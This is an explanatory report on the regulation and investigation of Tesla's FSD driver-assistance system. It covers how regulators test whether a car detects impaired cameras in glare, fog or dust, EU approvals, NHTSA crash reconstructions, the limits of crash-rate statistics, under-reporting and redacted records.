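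Regulators can check rules about the driver's attention fairly easily, by having a test driver look away and timing the warning. It is harder to check whether a car detects when its perception is unreliable. A rule can require a warning whenever the car detects that its cameras are impaired, but a car that fails to detect the problem will give no warning. To test for this failure, regulators would have to expose the car to many kinds of glare, fog and dust.

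At least twelve EU countries had allowed FSD by December 2026, under the name Tesla Assisted Driving. Approval for the whole EU requires the support of 15 member states that together have 65% of its population. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch file on the system is sealed, so outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind these decisions.

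### How failures happen and how often

An investigation can reconstruct a failure in detail. NHTSA can use a car's video and data logs to establish when dust first appeared, when the software detected it, when the alert came and what the driver did. Even a few such cases can show that a design has a weakness. Crash rates could not reveal, for example, that Tesla's alert had lost its chime.

The nine crashes alone don't show how often the failure happens, because that depends on how many miles owners drove with FSD on in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes in 100 million miles would be one every 11 million miles, while nine in 1 million would be one every 111,000. People driving without assistance crash in fog too, so the rate would mean little without a comparison.

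The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from the company's statistics.

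Public attention can instead raise the number of reported incidents. In a separate investigation of FSD cars that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes, the count rose from 58 incidents in October 2025 to 80 by December (Electrek, 2026). Drivers' complaints accounted for 62 of the 80. FSD may have been making more mistakes, or more people may have complained after hearing about the investigation.

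Redaction makes it harder for outsiders to learn even how a failure happened. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal US crashes for which federal records listed Autopilot or FSD as on, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those records. Popa describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance on had stopped in live traffic lanes, and Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped.

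In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, with Autopilot and manually since July 2024. The agency could use those figures to calculate crashes per mile for each mode, although it would still have to account for the types of road. It doesn't ask for mileage by weather or visibility, so the figures won't be enough to calculate how often FSD crashes in fog.
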